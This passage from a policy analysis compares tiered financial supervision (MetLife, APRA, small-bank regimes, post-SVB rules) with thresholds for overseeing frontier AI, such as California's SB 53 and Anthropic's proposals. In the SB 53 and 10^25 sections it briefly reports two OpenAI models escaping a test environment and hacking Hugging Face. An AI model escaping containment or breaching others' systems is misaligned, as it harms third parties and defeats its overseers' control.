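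MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation as "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for an agency decision without adequate reasons. She had three objections. The council had assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow, although its own 2012 guidance said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress. It had also predicted serious damage to other firms without estimating their losses, and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

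In the allocation formula's terms, the council had looked at L, the harm from a failure, and ignored p, the chance of one. The council's own insurance expert, Roy Woodall, had voted against the designation because he found the scenario behind it implausible. The scenario assumed that huge numbers of customers would cash in their policies at once, although many life policies can't be cashed in or carry a penalty for doing so. On this view, the council had applied its experience of bank runs to life insurance, where runs are rare.

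There is also a good case that the ruling let a dangerous kind of firm escape stricter supervision. Northern Rock's supervisor did estimate the chance of failure, got it badly wrong and relaxed its supervision as a result. At the time of the ruling, banks with over $50 billion in assets entered the stricter tier without any estimate of their vulnerability or of what entry would cost them. Jacob Lew, the Treasury secretary, said the court had imposed requirements that Congress never enacted. Two former Fed chairmen, Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, backed the government's appeal.

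The appeals court never decided who was right, because the government dropped the case in January 2018. By then, a new president's appointees held several seats on the council. The council had released AIG in September 2017 by six votes to three, and it released Prudential in October 2018, which left no designated non-bank companies. AIG's release was easy to justify because the company had roughly halved in size since the crisis, but Prudential had grown since its designation. The council said it now had a better analysis of how Prudential's troubles might spread, and it gave weight to state supervision. That may be true, but the council's membership had also changed, and it is not clear that Prudential had become any less risky.

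Designation did influence some companies while it lasted. General Electric sold most of its finance arm, which the council had also designated, and the arm was released from designation in 2016. In January of that year, MetLife announced plans to separate much of its US retail business, partly because of the regulatory burden. If shrinking made such firms less dangerous, the threat of a higher tier did some good even where firms did not stay in it. Nobody can compare the insurers' safety with and without the full regime, because the Fed never finished the special capital rules it had planned for them.

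The case also shows why a designation is easier to challenge in court than a formula. An authority that designates a company must defend its reasoning about that company, possibly against a very well-funded opponent, whereas a bank that crosses an asset threshold has little to sue over. The European Commission would have to defend its reasoning as the council did if it designated an AI model below the AI Act's compute threshold and the provider sued.

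### The end of the global list

The Financial Stability Board named nine insurers as globally systemically important in July 2013, including AIG, MetLife, Prudential Financial, Allianz and Axa. Insurers objected from the start, and their research body, the Geneva Association, had argued since 2010 that the danger came from particular activities, such as selling credit default swaps, rather than from large insurers as such.

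The international body of insurance supervisors adopted an approach much closer to this in November 2019. Its framework monitors risky activities across the whole industry as well as at individual insurers, and supervisors apply stricter measures where they find risk building up. The Financial Stability Board suspended its list, then abandoned it in December 2022.

The insurers got much of what they wanted, but their argument was serious. Brunnermeier and colleagues had also proposed sorting firms by what they do, and a list of large insurers would miss a group of smaller ones that had all taken the same risk. The disadvantage of sorting by activity is that supervisors must recognise a dangerous activity in time, which AIG's supervisors did not, and must have power over every firm engaged in it.

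### How California's bill changed

The amendments to California's SB 53 are the best record of an AI oversight tier changing under pressure. In early July 2025 the bill had a single threshold. Any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" and had to meet every requirement in the bill. That version would also have let the state's Attorney General redefine the term by regulation from 2027.

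At its July hearing, the lower house's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid overburdening start-ups. It also proposed yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow (*SB 53*, 2025).

By September the bill had changed again, and a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed a dozen amendments made "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly recommendations to the legislature from the Department of Technology. The audits were removed only about a week before the final votes, as Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported at the time.

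Two less conspicuous amendments may matter more. Under the July text, a large developer's duties applied to all its foundation models (broadly trained models that can do many tasks), though it could explain why some posed no material risk. The September text excluded models below the compute threshold, which created a reporting gap for leading models trained below it. Jared Kaplan's disclosure later exposed this gap.

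The other amendment narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July text included a loss of control that caused financial or property damage, but the final text leaves this out. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI might have had to report the incident if the hack caused financial damage.

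Some changes went against the companies. The number of deaths or serious injuries that counted as a catastrophe fell from more than 100 to more than 50. The July changes would have left developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue line with no obligations, but the final text required them to publish a short report and disclose incidents. The power that the Attorney General lost was also limited, since it could not have brought poorly funded developers, or those well behind the frontier, into the tier without a new law.

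Four imaginary developers show how much depends on these choices. The last column applies a proposal that Anthropic published in 2026.

| Developer | SB 53, early July 2025 | After the July changes | SB 53 as enacted | Anthropic's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $50 million revenue, $300 million research spending | Full duties | None | Light duties | None |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $300 million revenue, $500 million research spending | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties | None |
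| 5 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion research spending | None | None | None | Full duties |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, $50 million revenue, $300 million research spending | None | None | None | None |

The committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposing the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association as opposing it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also attributed the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. But the analysis doesn't match amendments to the groups that requested them, so it can't show who moved the revenue threshold or why the new figure was $500 million.

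LawAI had predicted the loss of the updating power, warning in comments on the draft of the governor's expert report that California's AI laws would probably lack ways to update their scope unless someone championed them. Companies just above a revenue threshold have an obvious reason to oppose it, but a power to revise definitions in 2027 has few obvious defenders because nobody knows yet whom it will help. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation praises the law's light touch but doubts that the Department of Technology can persuade the legislature to act on its recommendations.

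### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August request would extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, which closely matches what OpenAI's own models had done. The request would add duties for developers in the regulated tier, but it did not seek to change the compute or revenue thresholds.

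Anthropic has proposed moving the thresholds. When it endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that this threshold might miss some powerful models. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that the federal government cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually, and a capability threshold might eventually supplement them.

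Anthropic had earlier suggested lower financial thresholds, which PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives as roughly $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. Its later proposal raised the revenue threshold fivefold, to the figure in California's law.

In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, objected to its 10^25 threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

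This is a sound criticism of a compute threshold used on its own. A chip that achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second needs about 7 million hours to complete 10^25 operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise, while 10^26 operations cost ten times as much. But the June framework also requires large revenue or research spending, so a start-up with neither would be exempt however much compute it used. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs describing the draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language. If a bill keeps both financial tests, Sacks's "eventually" can only refer to companies that have grown far beyond the start-up stage.

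Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Independent evaluators would check the models, but the developer could pay them. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The bill would also override state laws such as SB 53, so only Congress could then make the rules stricter.

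A lower threshold can come with lighter duties. The draft set its compute threshold at a tenth of California's, yet critics thought it would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

A company can also influence a tier by leaving its threshold vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the provisions for overriding state law in OpenAI's federal proposal from that spring were far more developed than the definitions of thresholds. If Congress passed the override provisions first, state thresholds would disappear before federal ones were ready.

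### Escape or burden

SVB and MetLife fit a familiar pattern, in which a firm lobbies to raise a threshold, or goes to court, to escape closer oversight. Sacks accuses Anthropic of the opposite. In October 2025 he said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry or company bends the rules to its own advantage. Here the advantage would come from duties that a rich company can easily afford and its smaller competitors can't.

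Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a later version of the charge by saying that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and help smaller ones. He pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or training costs (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

The published thresholds mostly support Amodei. Anthropic raised its proposed revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which a company trying to burden start-ups would not do. It wasn't trying to exempt itself either, since its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year by August 2026, 130 times the higher threshold.

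The capture account is more convincing for companies just above the line. If the duties cost a fixed $10 million a year, they would take 2 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and about 0.015 per cent from one that earns $65 billion. A developer that already tests its models and publishes the results also has less new work to do than an equally large competitor that doesn't. Neither effect proves that Anthropic wants these duties for commercial reasons, because a company that thought the practices necessary for safety would probably have adopted them early too.

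The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in start-ups, also campaigned against SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, which set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. In a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, one of the firm's partners described founders as blindsided by the bill. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that in 2026 a lobbying group backed by the firm opposed an Illinois bill requiring third-party audits, although the bill covers only the very largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill. Opponents have warned about harm to start-ups under very different thresholds, which suggests that moving the threshold would not satisfy all of them. Investors could still reasonably fear that a legislature will lower a threshold once it exists.

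Hashim's alternative explanation for the leaked draft is that Anthropic may have wanted to limit officials' power over the company after the federal government acted against it earlier in the year. This would explain why the draft combined a low compute line with high barriers to blocking a model. Neither a wish to escape oversight nor a wish to burden competitors explains that combination well.

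### What would tell the motives apart

A firm's position is most informative when its interests conflict with its stated reasons. If Anthropic supported a duty that cost it more than its rivals, such as a limit on a product where it leads the market, its support would be hard to explain as regulatory capture. If it dropped a proposal as soon as the proposal began to affect its own releases, its earlier support was probably not sincere. Comparing a company's public statements with the amendments it requests in private would also help. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic sought and won a major softening of SB 1047 and then didn't endorse it. But the company did tell the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so the episode can be read in more than one way.

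Researchers could also estimate how much each proposed threshold would cost the developers near it, and check whether companies' positions match those costs. For California, they would need to know which developers had revenue between $100 million and $500 million in 2025 and had trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If there were none, the higher revenue threshold initially saved no developer any money, and companies were lobbying over future costs or something else in the bill.

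Companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying each quarter, which issues and bills they lobby on and which institutions they contact, but not what they ask for. As a result, two companies on opposite sides of a bill can file nearly identical reports. Legislative records show companies' positions and sometimes the exact wording they requested, but an amendment that matches a company's request may have had other supporters, or the legislator may have planned it anyway.

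Even when companies succeed in changing a rule, the effect on safety can also be unclear. SVB got the higher threshold it wanted, but it might have failed under the old rules too. In California the audits would not have started until 2030, so nobody can yet say how removing them affects safety.

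## How supervisors have redesigned their tiers

Supervisors also redraw tiers themselves, sometimes after a failure and sometimes because small firms complain about the burden. Besides moving a threshold, a redesign can change what a supervisor must do when a firm becomes riskier, what a small firm must do in return for simpler rules, and how a firm leaves its tier.

### Australia's attention score

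The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) had no formal way to rank insurers by risk when HIH collapsed in 2001. In October 2002 it introduced two tools. The first rates how likely each firm is to fail and how much harm its failure would do. The second turns those ratings into a "stance", which guides how hard supervisors press the firm.

APRA's *Probability and Impact Rating System* (2018) explains the arithmetic. Supervisors score each firm from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) on categories such as its board, liquidity and lending. For most kinds of risk they give one score for the danger inherent in the business and another for how well managers control it, then average the two. A bank whose lending scores 3.4 for inherent risk and 2.6 for control therefore gets 3.0 for credit risk. Supervisors weight the categories by their importance to the firm, score its capital and earnings in a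 similar way, and arrive at an overall risk score, R. The probability index is roughly the fourth power of this score, with a minimum of 1:

P = R⁴

APRA chose the fourth power because long-run default records show a similar pattern, with defaults rising steeply as credit ratings get worse. A firm with an R of 2 has a probability index of 16, and one with an R of 3 has an index of 81.

The impact index, I, starts from what the firm owes its customers and others. APRA raises it for firms that would be hard to replace, such as specialist insurers of doctors. It measures the index in market shares, so that growth in the whole industry doesn't gradually push every firm into a higher class. The attention score combines the two indices:

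A = √(P·I)

A bank with an R of 3 and an impact index of 22.5, which APRA classes as high, has an attention score of √(81 × 22.5), or about 43. If its R improved to 2, the score would fall to 19. A medium-impact firm on the verge of failure scores 24, slightly more than a much larger healthy firm with an impact index of 500 and the lowest probability index, which scores 22.

Under APRA's index, doubling a firm's expected harm raises its attention score by about 40 per cent. In the earlier allocation formula, doubling the harm added a fixed number of examiner-years, which is a smaller proportional increase for riskier firms. APRA's index therefore gives more weight to the riskiest firms. It also has no cut-off below which a firm gets no attention, though APRA uses the score to help plan staffing, not to set fixed hours.

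A wrong estimate of R does as much damage in APRA's system as it did in Britain, where the Financial Services Authority underestimated the risk at Northern Rock. If supervisors gave the bank in the example a 1 instead of a 3, its attention score would drop from 43 to 5. APRA tries to catch such errors by comparing similar firms, consulting outside credit ratings and reviewing past judgements with hindsight, but it accepts that the ratings are ultimately subjective.

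### From a score to a stance

The stance depends on the probability and impact ratings, not on the attention score. APRA's *Supervisory Oversight and Response System* (2017) describes four stances:

| Stance | Condition of the firm | What APRA typically does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Able to meet its obligations in any reasonably foreseeable conditions | Routine reviews and data analysis |
| Oversight | Sound for now, but with weaknesses that could matter in extreme conditions | More frequent reviews, more detailed data, persuasion |
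| Mandated improvement | Puts customers or the financial system at risk unless it changes | Requires a plan with deadlines; can demand more capital, limit growth or change managers |
| Restructure | Close to failure, or an unacceptable risk | Replaces managers, withdraws licences, merges the firm or winds it up |

The bank with an R of 3 would be a natural candidate for mandated improvement. No firm may stay in that stance permanently; it must recover, leave the industry or move to restructure. This requirement addresses the problem at Signature Bank, where a poor risk grade did not oblige anyone to act.

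Over eight years, 218 institutions spent time in the two most severe stances, according to Money Management's *APRA report details exits and failures* (2012). Fifty of them recovered and returned to a milder stance, 142 left the industry without loss to their customers, and six failed. The other 20 were presumably still in one of the two stances when the count was made.

Only six of the 218 firms failed, but nobody knows how many would have failed without APRA's intervention. A licensing law may also explain many of the exits. In a case study for IOPS (2012), an international body of pension supervisors, APRA notes that pension fund trustees have needed a licence since 2006 and that their number fell substantially as a result. Some weak funds probably closed or merged because of this law.

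APRA also grew from just under 400 staff when HIH collapsed to around 600 after its expansion of 2003 to 2005, according to the Australian Treasury's *APRA Capability Review* (2019). The review reports that people often credit APRA's more forceful culture with helping Australia through the 2008 crisis. But Australia also had booming exports to China, and its banks held few American mortgage securities, so the country's good record is weak evidence for the rating system in particular.

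An agency also needs enough supervisors to give firms the attention its formula allocates. The Australian Treasury found that by 2019 APRA had reduced its core supervisory staff while its central teams grew. According to the case study for IOPS, it was also hard to stop supervisors from treating the ratings as a box-ticking exercise, and training them to use their own judgement took years.

### Australia's 2020 replacement

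By the late 2010s, an official inquiry had exposed widespread misconduct at Australian financial firms, and cyberattacks had become a greater threat. The IMF's *Australia Financial Sector Assessment Program Detailed Assessment of Observance* (2019) recommended that APRA periodically assess banks' risk management and governance more comprehensively. APRA thought its old tools had served it well but no longer suited these risks, and it planned to replace them during 2020 and 2021.

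The new model gives each firm a separate tier and stage. The tier, from 1 to 4, reflects the firm's size, its complexity, its links with other firms and how hard it would be to replace or wind up. Supervisors decide how intensely to supervise the firm based on its stage, which runs from 1 to 5 and reflects how risky it appears. A small firm can therefore stay in a low tier and still face intense supervision. Supervisors can also raise or lower scores across a whole industry when conditions change, which would be slower to do firm by firm. Under its 2026–27 plan, APRA still sets each firm's supervisory programme by tier and stage.

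The old system used the same rating model for firms of every size, while the new one uses a simpler assessment for Tier 4 firms. This saves time, but it gives supervisors fewer chances to notice that a small firm belongs in a higher stage.

APRA has separate tiers for its written rules on banks. Its *Finalising a third tier in the banking framework* (2026) creates a top tier for banks with more than A$300 billion in assets and raises the threshold for the middle tier from A$20 billion to A$30 billion. Some banks wanted the middle threshold set at A$40 billion to A$60 billion. Others proposed a percentage of the banking system's total assets, which would adjust automatically as the industry grew. APRA preferred a dollar figure because it is simpler and more transparent, and promised to review the top threshold regularly.

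A bank that moves up a tier now automatically gets at least 12 months to comply with the stricter rules, and APRA can extend the period. A bank that doubles in size every year could cross A$30 billion and reach A$60 billion before the rules applied, much as Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew faster than its transition period allowed for. The separate stages reduce this danger because supervisors can put more pressure on a fast-growing bank immediately. The Federal Reserve had similar freedom with SVB in principle, but its officials worried about appearing to apply the stricter standards early.

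### Simpler rules with a safety margin

In 2022 the Basel Committee issued guidance on simplified regimes for smaller banks. It wanted the regimes to be simple to implement but conservative, so that a bank excused from a complicated calculation would not hold less capital against losses as a result. Restoy had proposed the same approach three years earlier.

Countries have followed the first half of this advice more consistently than the second. BIS's *Simple, resilient and proportional*, a 2026 study of small-bank rules in six jurisdictions, finds that all six use asset size to decide which banks qualify for simpler rules, but their thresholds differ widely. China drops two parts of the capital calculation for small banks and sets a higher minimum ratio in return. Switzerland and the United States replace the risk-weighted ratio with a leverage ratio above the Basel minimum. The EU mainly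 simplifies reporting and disclosure and leaves capital and liquidity requirements largely unchanged. Brazil simplifies capital rules only slightly and keeps most supervisory reports. Two of the six have no numerical liquidity requirement for small banks, which is hard to call conservative because banks usually fail when they run out of cash.

In the American version, the safety margin depends on the bank's assets. The 9 per cent leverage ratio makes a bank with mostly safe assets hold more capital than the ordinary rules would. Those rules require 10.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, including a standard buffer, so a bank whose assets have an average risk weight above 86 per cent needs less capital under the leverage ratio. Because the regime is optional, it is most attractive to banks with risky loans. In November 2025 the US agencies proposed lowering the ratio to 8 per cent, which would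 reduce the break-even weight to 76 per cent and let more banks hold less capital by opting in.

For this reason the BIS study recommends adding safeguards to the entry criteria. An authority can limit a bank's trading and foreign business, require minimum capital and liquidity, or exclude a bank with poor supervisory ratings. Using ratings lets supervisors exclude a bank based on what they know about it, even if it is small enough to qualify. The study also recommends transitional rules to stop banks near a threshold from repeatedly entering and leaving the simpler regime.

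### Small British banks and small European insurers

The UK has recently created a lighter regime for small banks, and the EU has created one for small insurers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, runs the UK regime, which covers "small domestic deposit takers". The EU created its class of "small and non-complex" insurers in a 2025 revision of its insurance law. Both regimes were meant to reduce the fixed costs of complying with rules designed for large international firms, and neither was a response to a failure.

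| | Small UK banks | Small EU insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | In stages from 2024, with simpler capital rules from January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Size limit | £20 billion in assets, as set in 2023 | €1 billion in life insurance obligations; €100 million in yearly non-life premiums |
| Other entry criteria | Mostly UK lending, little trading, no internal risk models for capital | Little foreign business, mostly conventional investments, no internal risk model; non-life insurers must also have covered claims and costs from premiums, on average, over three years |
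| Who decides | The bank opts in by consenting to modified rules | The insurer notifies its supervisor, which normally has two months to object |
| How a firm leaves | The PRA can revoke the modification | The insurer loses its status after two consecutive years outside the criteria; the supervisor can withdraw particular simplifications sooner if it has serious concerns |

Both regimes exclude firms that use their own risk models to set capital requirements. This removes the incentive to understate risk that Behn and colleagues found at German banks. The UK also lets a small bank skip the test of stable funding over a year, but only if the bank gets at least half its funding from retail deposits, which customers tend not to withdraw suddenly. Northern Rock got less than a quarter of its funding from retail deposits, though it would have been too large for the regime anyway.

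The European profitability test is easier to get around. An insurer that underestimates future claims, as HIH did for years, looks more profitable than it is. But the insurer can't simply declare itself small, because its supervisor can object before the classification takes effect. By contrast, a provider claiming an exemption under the EU's AI Act only has to document and register the claim.

Under the European exit rules, an insurer can keep its status for two years after it stops qualifying. That is a long time for a fast-growing insurer, but it stops firms near a limit from changing tier every year. The supervisor can withdraw individual simplifications in the meantime, so closer oversight need not wait for the change of status. How well this works will depend on whether supervisors are willing to use that power. There is no record yet of failures or near-failures under either regime.

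### The United States after the 2023 failures

After SVB failed, the US bank agencies first tried to make the rules more uniform for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. In July 2023 they proposed capital rules that would have made all these banks count unrealised losses on bonds available for sale when calculating their capital. The agencies estimated that the proposal would raise capital requirements at large bank holding companies by about 16 per cent in total. In August they proposed that these banks issue a minimum amount of long-term debt. Holders of this debt would take losses before depositors if a bank failed, so uninsured depositors would have less reason to run.

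Supporters of the capital proposal argued that the failures showed banks of this size could spread panic. Banks and their trade groups replied that more capital would make loans more expensive, and that SVB had failed because of bad management and a run. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, voted against the proposal, objecting that it would remove much of the difference between the rules for large and mid-sized banks.

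The opponents had a point about capital, because SVB would still have met its requirement comfortably if it had counted its unrealised losses on bonds available for sale. The debt proposal was better aimed at the run, though nobody can say whether panicking customers would have considered that the debt's holders would take losses before them.

In September 2024 Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, offered a much weaker capital plan. It would have exempted banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets from all the changes except the requirement to count unrealised losses. The agencies adopted neither version, and Barr left the post in early 2025. Bowman took over that June, and the emphasis moved from stricter rules to narrower supervision.

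In November 2025 the Fed published principles telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. Bowman also planned to cut the Board's supervision division by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. In March 2026 the agencies proposed new capital rules that would slightly lower requirements overall, but kept the idea that banks above $100 billion should count unrealised losses on bonds available for sale. Their April guidance on banks' risk models took the same approach, and examiners can't enforce it directly.

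Bowman's case draws on the same failures. Only one of SVB's many open findings concerned the interest-rate risk that ruined it. An examiner who has to follow up dozens of minor faults has less time for one that could ruin the bank. Barr, who stayed on as a governor, warned that the changes would weaken supervision and make examiners slower to act. Studies linking more supervisory hours to safer banks give his warning some support, but they don't show what happens when fewer examiners concentrate on the largest risks.

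The Fed gives large banks separate ratings for capital, liquidity and governance. Until November 2025, a bank with even one "deficient" rating lost its status as well managed, which limited its acquisitions. Now a bank with a single rating at the milder of the two deficient levels keeps that status, and the Fed no longer presumes that it will take enforcement action. Bowman argued that the old rule labelled many financially strong banks as badly managed. But under the new rule, SVB would also have counted as well managed in August 2022, seven months before it failed. Its governance rating was deficient at the milder level, and its capital and liquidity ratings were satisfactory.

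### Official discretion over AI models

The US federal government has set no public threshold for the most capable AI models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

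This is the purest form of designation, in which officials single out a model and decide what its developer may do with it. Its main advantage is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. By contrast, SVB waited 20 months for its first rating as a large bank, and California's yearly review of its definitions can only produce recommendations to the legislature. Officials can also act on a dangerous capability however little compute went into the model. They can reverse the decision when they learn more, and the two Anthropic models were unavailable for less than three weeks.

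But nobody outside the government can tell what puts a model in this position. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. A developer therefore can't work out in advance which tests to run or which safeguards would be enough, and its competitors can't check whether officials would treat a similar model the same way. Anthropic had been in conflict with the federal government earlier that year, and without published criteria an outsider has no good way to tell a safety decision from a political one.

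An authority has reasons to keep some details secret, since a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them, and a full explanation of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. But it can publish its method without publishing its results. APRA publishes how it calculates the attention score. It tells each firm its own rating so that the firm can respond, but forbids the firm to disclose it because a bad rating might start a run. The federal arrangement for AI is closer to the reverse, since the public learned which models officials had acted against but not what standard they had used.

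Another difference is access to the courts. MetLife could sue and hold the Financial Stability Oversight Council to its own published guidance. An AI developer that cooperates with a voluntary request gets no formal decision to challenge, and one that refuses may expect export controls.

An authority could keep most of the speed by acting first and explaining soon afterwards. It would publish in advance which capabilities concern it and what kinds of evidence it accepts. After issuing an order, it would give the developer written reasons within a fixed number of days. The restriction would lapse unless the authority renewed it. Bank supervisors already have broad emergency powers within published rules, so this would not require a new kind of law.

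A body that neither builds models nor answers directly to ministers could also assign the tiers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways of assigning AI tiers. Developers can assign tiers themselves, which is fast but lacks independent checking. Lawmakers can set thresholds, which carry authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent evaluator that certifies a model's tier against published tests. They would sort models by capability, autonomy, area of use, and purpose and safety record, and assign the highest tier that any of these measures indicates. The evaluator could place a model one tier higher until its developer showed that it was safe.

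The proposal mainly concerns who should be allowed to use a model, and nobody has tried it. The highest-measure rule would catch a model that scores low on compute but high on autonomy. California's law would miss that model because it applies only when two conditions are both met. The rule would also cover more models that are harmless, and the evaluator would need staff and access on the scale of a bank supervisor's, which no AI institute has.

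### Features that address known failures

Several features recur in these designs, each responding to a past failure in banking or insurance. The evidence that these failures happen is usually stronger than the evidence that the features prevent them. Even scheduled reviews can run late. Australia has committed to an IMF assessment of its financial system every five years, but the reports listed in the Council of Financial Regulators' *International Assessments* came out six to seven years apart, in 2006, 2012, 2019 and 2026.

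| Feature | Failure it addresses | Where authorities have used it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A floor of duties for every firm | Firms understate their risk to get lighter treatment | Basel leverage ratio; incident reports from all frontier developers in California | Moderate. Theory mostly supports a floor, though Colliard finds that it can push lending towards riskier banks |
| Growth triggers | A firm outgrows its tier before stricter oversight begins, as SVB did | The FDIC's quarterly grade took account of fast growth but did not force action | Weak. The failures are well documented, but no binding trigger has a track record |
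| Power to move a firm up | A firm is dangerous despite being below the threshold | APRA's stances and stages; US designation of insurers; the EU's AI Act | Moderate. APRA's results are encouraging but lack a comparison group, and the US designations did not last |
| Sampling of lower tiers | Small firms hide problems because nobody looks | Bank of Italy inspections of small local banks | Fairly strong for banks, where inspections uncovered hidden bad loans. Untested for AI, though the EU's register of exempt systems could supply a list to sample |
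| Outside assignment | A firm chooses its own tier or supplies favourable estimates | APRA's ratings; supervisors' power to object to an EU insurer's classification | Strong that firms' own estimates can be biased; weak that outside evaluators would classify AI models better |
| Scheduled review of thresholds | A fixed threshold drifts away from the risk it was meant to capture | APRA's bank tiers; California's yearly recommendations on its definitions | Strong that AI compute thresholds drift; weak that reviews correct them in time |
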